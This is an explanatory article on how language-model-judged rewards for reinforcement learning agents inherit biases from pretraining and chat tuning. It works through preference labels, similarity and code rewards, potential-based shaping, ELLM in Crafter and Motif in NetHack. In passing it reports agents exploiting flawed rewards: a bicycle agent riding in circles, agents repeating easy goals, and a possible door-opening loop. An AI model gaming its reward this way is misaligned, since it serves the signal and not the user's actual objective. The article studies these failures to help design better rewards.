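# Human priors and inherited biases in language-model rewards for agents

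## How a language model's judgment becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers now often use a language-model reward, which is computed from the judgment that a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, makes of the agent's behaviour. The user then doesn't have to write a formula for what they want. The reward also reflects material the user never supplied, because the model learned from a large body of human writing and, usually, from further tuning by its developer. An inherited prior is a tendency in the reward that comes from this training and not from the user's prompt or the environment.

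### A robot, a sock and a vase

Suppose the agent is a household robot that has to put a sock into a laundry basket. The state is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the robot, the sock and the basket, and the condition of everything else in the room, such as a vase on a low table. The actions are what the robot can do next, such as take a step, grip or let go. The reward is the number that follows each action. The policy is the rule the robot learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. The environment determines the states, the actions and their effects, but the designer has to supply the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

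Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward r at step t contributes γ^t · r to that sum, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for putting the sock in the basket. The straight route, which knocks the vase off the table, reaches the basket at step 4, for a discounted reward of 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The detour around the table takes until step 6 and gets about 0.53, so training pushes the policy toward the straight route. A penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase at step 2 would subtract about 0.16 from the straight route's total, leaving 0.49, and training would then favor the detour.

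In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the example of an agent knocking over a vase to show that a reward for one task implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the room. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm. The paper argues that the designer's objective should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

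The user's objective is what the person who set the task wants, whether or not the prompt states it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that users often understand this objective only implicitly. They propose first learning a reward from the user's feedback, then training a policy to maximise it. This approach assumes that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. A language-model reward keeps both steps but replaces the human judge with a language model.

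### Base models and chat models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual scale at billions of adjustable parameters and several terabytes of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and tuning it to be a helpful and harmless assistant produces a chat model. The tuning uses tasks phrased as instructions and, usually, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the predominant method for aligning large language models. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the language model is trained to increase that reward. So a chat model that judges a robot has usually been trained on a learned reward itself, using feedback from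 people who were not thinking about robots.

### Four ways to get a reward

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four constructions side by side.

The simplest method is to ask the language model for a score. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 for agents that negotiate or play small matrix games. Their prompt combines a description of the task, the user's objective (stated outright or shown through examples), a text account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the behaviour meets the objective. One hand-written program turns the agent's behaviour into text, and another turns the model's answer into 1 or 0. The text that describes a state or event to the model is called a caption, and the model's judgment depends a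 fair amount on it. Kwon and colleagues list the yes/no reward as a limitation, since it cannot distinguish a nearly tidy room from a wrecked one. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues instead asked for a number from 0 to 5, higher for more progress toward the goal.

Numbers of this kind are hard to give consistently, and comparisons are easier. The second construction therefore shows the model two captions and asks which is better. The answer is a preference label: one caption, the other, or neither. A reward model, a network trained to give a number to each behaviour so that the numbers reproduce the labels, then does the scoring while the agent learns. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built a reward for the video game NetHack in this way. (Writers on language-model training use the term more widely. *RRC* (2026) separates "discriminative" reward models,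 which output a number, from "generative" ones, which write their preference out as text.)

The link between labels and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The reward model assigns scores r(a) and r(b) to the two behaviours. Suppose a is "the sock is in the basket", with r(a) = 2, and b is "the sock is on the floor", with r(b) = 1. Then P, the predicted probability that a is preferred to b, is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Fitting adjusts the scores until such probabilities match the labels. A new label favouring a widens the gap between the scores a little, since 0.73 is less than 1, while a label favouring b narrows it by a larger step. A label of "neither" counts as half a vote for each behaviour and pulls the scores together.

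Only differences between rewards affect the formula's probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. The size of the fitted gap between two rewards depends on how consistently the labels favour one option. Suppose the language model picks the basket over the floor in 3 comparisons out of 4. The best-fitting gap is then ln(3), about 1.1. If it picks an intact vase over a broken one in 19 comparisons out of 20, the gap is ln(19), about 2.9. The reward model will therefore give the vase much more weight, although no one stated how much either outcome is worth.

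Similarity rewards compare the goal with the caption without asking a question. An encoder network turns the two texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, u and v, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). The reward is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. ELLM, a 2023 method by Du and colleagues in which a language model also proposes the goals, uses this kind of reward. Because the reward depends on the encoder, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) stresses the quality of the embeddings. An encoder may place "the vase is on the table" and "the vase was on the table" close together, even though the difference is crucial for the robot.

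In the last construction, the language model writes the reward as a program. For the sock, the program might add 1 when the sock's position matches the basket's and subtract a little for each step. The model's judgment is written into the code, which then computes the score without the model. Some methods have the model write several candidate programs, train an agent on each, and keep the one whose agent completes the task most often. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a hammering task where this selection can go wrong. The selected program puts heavy weight on the nail, and the robot may learn to strike it with the handle. They instead select candidates by agreement with preference labels.

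The best construction for training agents depends on the setting. In the 2024 comparison, which used Llama 3 for text and a vision-language model, PaliGemma, for images, preference labels were the only method that worked across web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm, and similarity did worst. Reward code did well only with the right inputs. Code that GPT-4o wrote from camera images scored 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. Ni and colleagues tested newer models on seven simulated robot tasks, where two code methods averaged about 75% success, compared with 56.8% for a method based on preference labels and 4.8% for a similarity score. Their own blend of code and preference labels reached 99.0%, almost level with a hand-designed reward. These figures measure task success, so they don't show how much of the model's own tendencies each construction passes on.

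### Where something other than the user's wish can enter

There are five places where the reward can pick up something that the user did not ask for.

| Entry point | Score | Preference labels | Similarity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | yes | yes | yes, through the encoder | yes, through what the program includes |
| Tuning into a chat model | if a chat model gives the score | if a chat model gives the labels | usually no | if a chat model writes the code |
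| Prompt | yes | yes | only the wording of the goal | yes |
| Captions | yes | yes | yes | no, but the list of state variables has the same effect |
| Fitted reward model | no | yes | no | no |

The training text affects all four methods, most clearly when the score comes directly from the probabilities that a model assigns to words. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes such scores as a measure of consistency with what the model learned in pretraining. An agent trained on them learns to produce whatever is most plausible by that standard. This is often what people want, but the scores don't measure whether it is.

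Chat tuning matters wherever a chat model does the judging or writes the reward code. In Motif, for instance, the chat version of Llama 2 produced the labels. The similarity rewards in the 2024 comparison used small encoders that were never tuned as assistants, so chat tuning could not have introduced bias there, though the encoders' other training could have.

Users state what they want through the prompt, but they rarely write all of it. The NetHack prompt in the 2024 comparison instructs the model to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Those examples are the researchers' idea of good play. The model must then choose the description that is more likely to make progress toward the goal. Under that criterion, damage might not count against a tidying robot, since breaking a vase need not slow the tidying. Wording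 can also make the reward more accurate. When Kwon and colleagues varied the parts of one negotiation prompt, the quality of the explanations attached to the examples had the largest effect on the reward's accuracy.

When a language model judges captions, the reward depends on what the captions include. If the program that describes the room never mentions the vase, the model's common sense cannot bring the vase into the reward. Captions can also be sparse. In Motif, they are NetHack's own messages, which appear on only 10 to 20% of screens. If pictures replace captions, someone still has to choose what the images show. Ni and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in the images for their reward models and pointed the camera at the objects, so a reward fitted to those images cannot directly register what the arm is doing. Reward code is limited by its list of state variables, because a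 program cannot penalise damage to an object that it has no variable for.

Only methods that use preference labels need a fitted reward model. The model has to generalise from a finite set of labels to behaviour that nobody labelled, and the agent keeps producing new behaviour as it learns. Klissarov and colleagues saw performance collapse in NetHack when they collected exploration labels once, in advance, and they suspect that the policy's frequent changes were the cause. The labels are also noisy. In tests by Ni and colleagues, a vision-language model comparing pairs of videos picked the one with higher task completion 51.5% of the time, picked the wrong one 15.0% of the time, and otherwise gave no preference. Ni and colleagues warn that biases in such outputs may propagate into rewards and policies, but they did not measure this. Fitting the reward model and training the agent can each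 reduce or amplify a skew in the language model's answers before it affects the agent's behaviour.

An inherited prior comes only from the training text and the chat tuning. The prompt, the captions and the fitted network determine how much of that prior reaches the agent, and they add their own errors. An agent's unexpected behavior may therefore come from a habit of human writing or from a line missing from a caption.

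### "Tidy the room"

Now suppose the user types only "tidy the room". In training, the robot sometimes puts the sock in the basket and leaves the vase intact, and sometimes puts the sock in the basket but breaks the vase. People who make such requests normally have conditions they don't state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot asked to move a box, which we want it to do without breaking a vase, scratching furniture or bumping into a person. So the user very likely wants the vase intact, even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

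A chat model asked for a score may well give the second outcome a lower one if the caption mentions the pieces. If it is asked to compare the two outcomes, it will probably choose the first, and the reward model will turn that choice into a number. A similarity reward may also fall if the encoder places "pieces on the floor" far from "a tidy room", but it would fall in much the same way for pieces of a jigsaw that a child is still working on. Reward code will account for the vase only if the language model wrote a term for it. In each case the robot may learn to walk around the table. The user's three words didn't mention a vase, so we need to ask where the penalty came from and what else came with it.

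## When an inherited prior helps and when it distorts

Most users, but not all, would want the reward to penalize breaking the vase. Suppose 20 people type "tidy the room". Nineteen want the vase intact, and the other is a film student who wants to record it shattering. The penalty helps the robot do what the 19 want, but it also leads the robot to ruin the student's recording by keeping the vase intact.

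### Help, distortion and other errors

A distortion is an inherited prior that makes the reward rank a behaviour the user likes less above one the user likes more, when the reward would have ranked them correctly without the prior. A helpful inductive bias is an inherited prior that leads the agent to the user's objective faster or more often than it would get there without the prior.

A researcher can look for a distortion without training an agent, by comparing the reward's ranking with the user's. Showing that a prior helps takes at least two training runs, one with the prior and one without. The same prior can both help and distort for a single user. For example, a reward that penalises scattered pieces may teach a robot to clear toys off the floor in half the time, but also wrongly favour clearing away a half-finished jigsaw that the user wants left on the rug.

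Random labelling noise differs from an inherited prior because it doesn't consistently favour one behaviour. Suppose the user prefers a to b, but random errors lead the language model to pick a in only 60% of comparisons. The majority favours b about 32% of the time with 5 labels, and about 2% of the time with 101. The fitted reward gap between a and b settles near ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is small but has the right sign. If an inherited prior makes the model pick b 60% of the time, the gap settles near −0.41, and more labels make the wrong order more stable.

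An agent can also earn reward through a flaw that no inherited prior created. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a classic case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a program for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The flaw was in the reward formula they designed, but a reward model fitted to preference labels can contain a similar one. One way to check is to have the language model rate a full description of the agent's final behaviour. If it rates behaviour like the circling as poor, the agent has probably exploited an error in the fitted reward. If it rates the behaviour as good, the error is already in the language model's judgment, though the prompt may have caused it.

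### The verdict as a prior plus evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a simple picture of how an inherited prior and the prompt could combine in a language model's verdict:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The prior odds describe how strongly the model favours a over b when nothing in the prompt bears on the choice. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a user who prefers a is to write this prompt than a user who prefers b. Multiplying the two gives the odds that the label favours a. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of those odds is the reward for a minus the reward for b.

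In this hypothetical example, a is the intact vase, b is the broken one, and the model favours a by 19 to 1. The likelihood ratios below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Likelihood ratio | Prior term | Prompt term | Reward gap | Chance that the label favours the intact vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the room" | 1 to 1 | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| "Clear the table, I don't care how" | 1 to 10 | 2.94 | −2.30 | 0.64 | 66% |
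| "Smash the vase, I'm filming it" | 1 to 1,000 | 2.94 | −6.91 | −3.96 | 2% |

The first prompt has no bearing on the vase, so the prior alone determines the answer. The second is weak evidence that the user doesn't mind breakage, but the intact vase is still preferred. If the numbers are right, this is the correct answer, since about two thirds of the people who write such a prompt would still want their vase. The third prompt is explicit enough to outweigh the prior.

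In this picture, the prior can distort the model's judgment if its odds are more extreme than people's actual wishes. At 999 to 1, even the instruction to smash the vase would leave the model undecided. Giving the prompt too little weight can also distort the judgment. But users make mistakes, so a good judge shouldn't ignore its prior whenever the prompt is explicit. If a user tells a robot to put the sock in the casket, the robot should probably still look for a basket.

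This is an idealisation, since language models need not compute anything like this sum and can misread an explicit instruction or follow only part of it. One experiment is consistent with it, however. Klissarov and colleagues altered the colour code in Wordle, a word game in which colours show which letters of a guess are right. The model's feedback then correlated very poorly with the true value of each position, but adding hints about the new code to the prompt restored the correlation. Their standard Wordle prompt explains the usual colours, so pretraining may not have been the only cause of the poor feedback. The result also does not show what an agent would have learned from this reward signal.

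### A preference for the ordinary route

When the prior is part of the verdict, the agent's own experience cannot correct it, because the agent learns whatever the reward favours. Reward shaping offers another place to put the prior. It adds extra rewards to guide an agent that already has a reward for its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged:

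F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s' is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged even if Φ is a poor guess. Without further assumptions about the environment, other kinds of bonus can change the best policy.

Suppose a robot can carry the laundry through the hallway, the ordinary route, or across the balcony, an odd one. The user's baby sleeps beside the hallway, so the user values the hallway at 1.0 and the balcony at 1.2. The task reward matches these values, but a language model adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for taking the ordinary route. The hallway now earns 1.5 and the balcony 1.2, so training favours the hallway. Any bonus above 0.2 would also reverse the choice.

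A potential, Φ, can express the same preference. Suppose Φ is 0.5 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. When the robot enters the hallway at step 0, it receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. When it leaves at step 1, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is −0.45 after discounting. This cancels the early reward for entering, so the hallway is still worth 1.0 and the balcony 1.2. Without the γ in the formula, the robot would have received 0.5 on entering, and the hallway would have been overvalued by 0.05.

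The cancellation works for a path of any length. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over N steps and finds that all the potentials in the middle drop out:

shaped total = original total + γ^N · Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Routes with the same start lose the same Φ(start), so that term cannot affect the choice between them. If the start had a potential of 0.3, the totals would be 0.7 and 0.9, and the balcony would still be ahead by 0.2. The potential at the end can affect the choice because the agent's actions determine where it finishes. Suppose there is one basket in the hallway and another on the balcony, and the episode stops when the robot reaches either. If the hallway keeps its potential of 0.5 when the episode stops, the robot never loses the 0.45 it gained by going there, and the hallway has the higher total, at 1.45.

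Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it short. In his example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If these potentials aren't set to zero, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The result holds even when the environment is stochastic. In the proof Klassen presents, subtracting Φ(s) from the long-run value of every action in state s gives the action values of the shaped task. Because the same amount is subtracted for every action in that state, the best action does not change.

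Reward code written by a language model may not have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards omit the discount correction and can include penalties for making no progress, so the guarantee does not cover them. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores higher. Bonuses at every step are riskier, since an agent may earn more by delaying the end of the task.

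*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds a potential from a language model's preferences. A small vision-language model labels pairs of images, and the method fits rewards to these labels, scales them to between 0 and 0.9, and sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The environment gives its own reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the last step still has a positive reward after shaping. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on simulated robot tasks and point out that wrong labels can reduce the gain in speed but cannot change which policy is best. Earlier methods that turned language-model preferences into a bonus, including Motif, lack this protection.

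Language models may be good at supplying potentials. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential were its true long-run value. In ordinary Wordle, Klissarov and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between a reward fitted to a language model's preferences and the value function of a near-optimal player.

The guarantee covers the best policy, which is not always the policy that training finds. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a shaping potential makes the same updates as one that starts with those potentials as its value estimates. So a potential acts like an initial guess that experience can overwrite. If the robot never tries the balcony, the guess in favour of the hallway can remain until training stops.

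A potential can also remove common sense that the user wanted. In the sock example, a penalty for breaking the vase made the detour worth more than the straight route. If the designer expresses that penalty as a potential, it cancels out, the straight route is worth more again, and the best policy breaks the vase. A potential cancels every preference that the task's own reward lacks, whether it is a taste for hallways or concern about vases.

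Potential-based shaping therefore suits tasks whose reward already includes everything the user cares about, where the agent only needs to learn faster. For "tidy the room", the language model has to supply part of the objective. If its judgment is the only reward and all of it is turned into a potential, every route from the same start would earn the same total reward, so the robot would earn no more by tidying than by doing nothing.

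### How training enlarges a small tilt

A prior that remains in the reward can affect behaviour far more than its size suggests. When people train a language model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy it started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that this kind of training approximates:

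π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(β · r(a))

The starting policy π₀ gives the probability of each behaviour before training, and π gives it afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and is used because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β weakens the penalty and gives the reward more influence.

If two behaviours are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward behaviour after training are exp(0.1β). At β = 1, the odds are about 1.1 to 1, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At β = 20, they are about 7.4 to 1, so the favoured behaviour appears 88% of the time. At β = 100, they exceed 22,000 to 1. With no penalty, the highest-scoring output receives all the probability, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

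These values of β are realistic for language models. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), gives the usual penalty weight as between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100. They calculate that at a weight of 0.1, an option that 80% of raters prefer gets 99.9999% of the probability. The Bradley-Terry gap for an 80/20 split is ln(4), and multiplying it by 10 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1.

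This pressure can be useful when the minority labels are random errors. Slocum and colleagues compare it to majority voting, and mention a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, largely because of noise. A strong push toward the majority removes some of that noise, but it amplifies a systematic bias just as readily. It can also produce a nearly fixed choice where the user is almost indifferent. In their example, a person who hardly cares which of two synonyms appears gets the same one nearly every time. If the user has no preference, the output loses variety, but this doesn't meet the definition of a distortion.

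The result also depends on the starting policy. If the favoured behaviour starts at a probability of only 10%, the same gap of 0.1 at β = 20 raises it to about 45%, and the other behaviour remains more common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias in trained language models to this dependence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the penalised training as a form of Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior. That prior belongs to the model being trained, whereas an inherited prior, as the term is used here, comes from the model that judges. An agent that is itself a language model can have both, so a skew in its behaviour does not by itself show that the reward is the cause.

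### Four ways to test a prior

The equation for the verdict suggests how to look for a prior. The reward gap is p + e, where p is the prior's contribution and e is the prompt's.

Removing the objective from the prompt sets e to zero, so any remaining preference comes from p or from how the captions describe the behaviours. Kwon and colleagues included a baseline of this kind. A strong preference without an objective shows that the judge has a default, which most users may want.

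Reversing the objective can separate the prior from the effect of the instruction. An evaluator can ask the model first to protect the vase and then to smash it, and measure each time how much higher the reward is for an intact vase than for a smashed one. If the two instructions are equally forceful, the gaps should be p + e and p − e, where p is the effect of the prior and e is the effect of the instruction. Half the sum of the gaps is then p, and half their difference is e. If the gaps were 5 and 1, p would be 3 and e would be 2. The reward would be higher for an intact vase even when the film student wants it smashed, which is a distortion. A model that handles negation badly could produce the same result, so it helps to state the reversed goal in several ways.

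One way to find the source of a bias in the rewards is to replace the language model that judges while keeping the prompt, captions and environment the same. If the bias changes with the model, it probably comes from the model's training. Christian and colleagues did something similar when they trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings, and the two ranked words about human values differently. Comparing a chat model with its base model can also separate the effect of chat tuning from that of the training text. A bias that stays the same across models is harder to interpret, because the models may have learned it from similar text or it may come from the captions.

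Training for longer can help show whether a prior only speeds up learning or changes which behaviour earns the most reward. If it only speeds up learning, an agent without it should eventually catch up. Otherwise, the difference should persist or grow. A higher reward can't show whether that difference is help or distortion, so it has to be judged against the user's own ranking of the behaviours.

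In experiments by Christian and colleagues, the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions of the reward model narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the difference substantially, and that many did not close the gap with versions built on a third model, Qwen. Those labels came from separate preference datasets, so they could counteract what the reward models had inherited. When a language model writes the labels, they already contain its prior, so adding more of them does not help the reward model correct it.

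## Common sense about useful behaviour

An inherited prior is most valuable when the agent has little other information. An agent that starts without knowledge must find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Suppose a task takes five particular actions in a row, and the agent can choose among 260 actions at each step. Choosing at random, it gets the sequence right about once in 1.2 trillion attempts. If it chooses at random from only the ten actions per step that a person would find sensible, and the right one is always among them, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts.

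### What people lose without prior knowledge

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps people. They built a browser game in which a character must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then changed the game to make particular kinds of knowledge useless, but kept its goal and shortest solution the same. Each version had 120 new players, who knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

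| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual pattern of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
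| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual knowledge about objects is useless | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did, so people had been using the pictures to work out what the game rewards. Losing the very general knowledge that things which stand out are worth visiting hurt players' performance more than any other single loss. Many players gave up on the hardest version, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them going.

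The changes might simply have made the screen harder to read. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, using a method that rewards curiosity. The agent needed about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people. It learned just as fast when objects lost their meaning or were hidden among decoys. It slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its neural network has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

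Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found rewards hidden elsewhere and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### ELLM: rewarding suggested goals

People's reliance on such knowledge is part of the case that Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, make for ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs". At each step, a program describes what the agent sees and carries. A language model reads the description with a list of permitted verbs and suggests goals, such as "chop tree". After the agent acts, another program writes a caption of what it did. The agent then earns a similarity reward for the goal g that comes closest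 to the caption, with E as the encoder:

r = max over g of cos(E(caption), E(g)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals.

Du and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Crafter normally has a single "do" action that attacks a zombie or eats a plant, depending on what is in front of the player. They replaced it with pairs of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed the agent to attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, suggested the goals.

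| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the context | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible under the game's physics | build a house | 5.0% | 0% |

Only some of the model's suggestions entered the training signal as rewarded goals. The game filtered out the impossible ones, most of which were sensible ideas that Crafter doesn't support. It didn't filter out the senseless ones, because the agent got credit for attempting an action in front of the right object, whether or not the action succeeded. As a result, almost a third of the rewarded goals went against common sense.

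With no other reward, the trained agent still unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Three methods that reward novelty each unlocked fewer than 3, and an agent with a hand-coded reward for exactly the valid goals unlocked about 9. Like the hand-coded reward, one of the novelty methods rewarded each goal once per episode and checked success exactly, but it also rewarded nonsense such as drinking a tree. The gap between fewer than 3 achievements and about 9 is therefore a fair measure of how much it helps to know which goals make sense, and ELLM closed roughly half of that gap.

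Some of that knowledge came from the researchers. The seven example goals in their prompt covered 6 of the 10 kinds of good goal for which the agent earned reward. In a preliminary test with only two example goals, performance held up even though the share of rewarded goals that were good fell to 44.4%. But the replacement prompt also contained hints, including instructions to use knowledge of Minecraft and not to suggest eating a skeleton.

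Missing suggestions may do more harm than bad ones. A bad suggestion wastes some of the agent's time, but Du and colleagues warn that a missing one can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. For example, Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can mine stone. They then used the trained agents to guide new agents' exploration on seven later tasks. ELLM was the only method with some success on every task, although results varied widely between runs.

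Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot returns misplaced objects to their proper places. They used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and asked an InstructGPT model a yes/no question about every pairing of an object with a place. The model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. During training on the suggested goals, ELLM placed more objects correctly than the other methods in three of the four rooms. It succeeded most often in the two rooms where the model had recognised the right places most reliably.

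Housekeep is a favourable setting for common sense because its "right" places come from a survey of where people think things belong, so the user's objective is close to an average of human opinion. Even so, some answers that counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. A particular user might well keep a vase there, and for that user the model's answer would be right despite the survey.

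Du and colleagues expect ELLM to help less where there are few goals to choose between, where human common sense is irrelevant, or where words can't express it, as in fine manipulation with a robot hand. Performance also depends on the wording of the prompt, and smaller models did worse. The method also needs captions, which come ready-made in a simulator but not in the real world. With a captioning model trained on 1,747 examples, performance dropped but remained fairly good. The captions sometimes led to rewards for the wrong achievement, often because two achievements shared a word such as "wood".

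### Motif: rewarding preferred events

ELLM can only reward goals that the language model suggests. Motif, also from 2023, instead has a model compare events that have already happened, so the model only has to recognise a useful event. Motif uses NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and levels that differ in every game.

Klissarov and colleagues first collected game screens from agents that were learning to maximise the score. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens and gave the messages from each pair to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their prompt asked the model to state what it knew about NetHack and its goal, analyse both messages, and then choose one or neither. A reward model fitted to these preference labels gives every message m a score r(m). Before the agent receives the score, two corrections apply:

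reward for m = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message with a score of 1 gives a reward of 1 the first time, 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. The total stays below about 1.21, however often the message appears. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, where Klissarov and colleagues expected the labels to be noisy.

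An agent trained on Motif's reward alone reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The agents also played differently. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where deeper levels hold more dangerous monsters. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner.

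Klissarov and colleagues also set tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a certain depth. Agents trained on that reward alone, or with a standard novelty bonus added, never reached the third or fourth level, while Motif made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster, but agents with the novelty bonus ended with a higher success rate.

The agents differed most strikingly in how they treated the pet that accompanies the player. The agent trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills from the player. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of games, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across runs. Klissarov and colleagues interpret this as human intuition carried over into the agent, which is plausible, since messages about kicking a kitten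 were among those the reward model ranked lowest. But the threshold turns low scores into 0, so the agent was not penalized for kicking the kitten. It may have spared its pet more often mainly because it no longer earned points for killing it. A comparison with an agent that had no reason to kill or protect the pet would help settle this.

### Why opening a door earns a reward

Motif's reward model gives some of its highest scores to the message "The door opens." and to messages about finding a hidden door or moving a boulder out of the way. An open door has little value in itself, but the model rewards events that usually lead to something good later.

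In reinforcement learning, the value function gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onward. Suppose that treasure worth 10 lies five steps behind half of all doors, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value at a newly opened door is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 3. An agent rewarded only for treasure has to find it, probably many times, before it learns that opening doors is useful. A reward of about 3 for opening the door gives it that information at once. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this may explain Motif's strong performance, because the agent no longer has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a success. Measurements in Wordle also found a close match between preference-based rewards and a value function.

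A value function, however, only estimates future reward, and Motif gives the agent that estimate as actual reward. The agent keeps the reward for opening a door even if the room behind it is empty. Without the count correction, it could get more reward by repeatedly opening and closing one door than by looking for treasure. The correction prevents this, but it counts messages rather than doors. If opening a second door produces the same message, the agent gets only an eighth as much reward, although that door may be just as promising.

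Some highly preferred messages, such as "It's a wall.", don't look like foresight. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to favour longer messages. The reward therefore reflects some of the model's biases as well as its common sense.

### Changing the prompt

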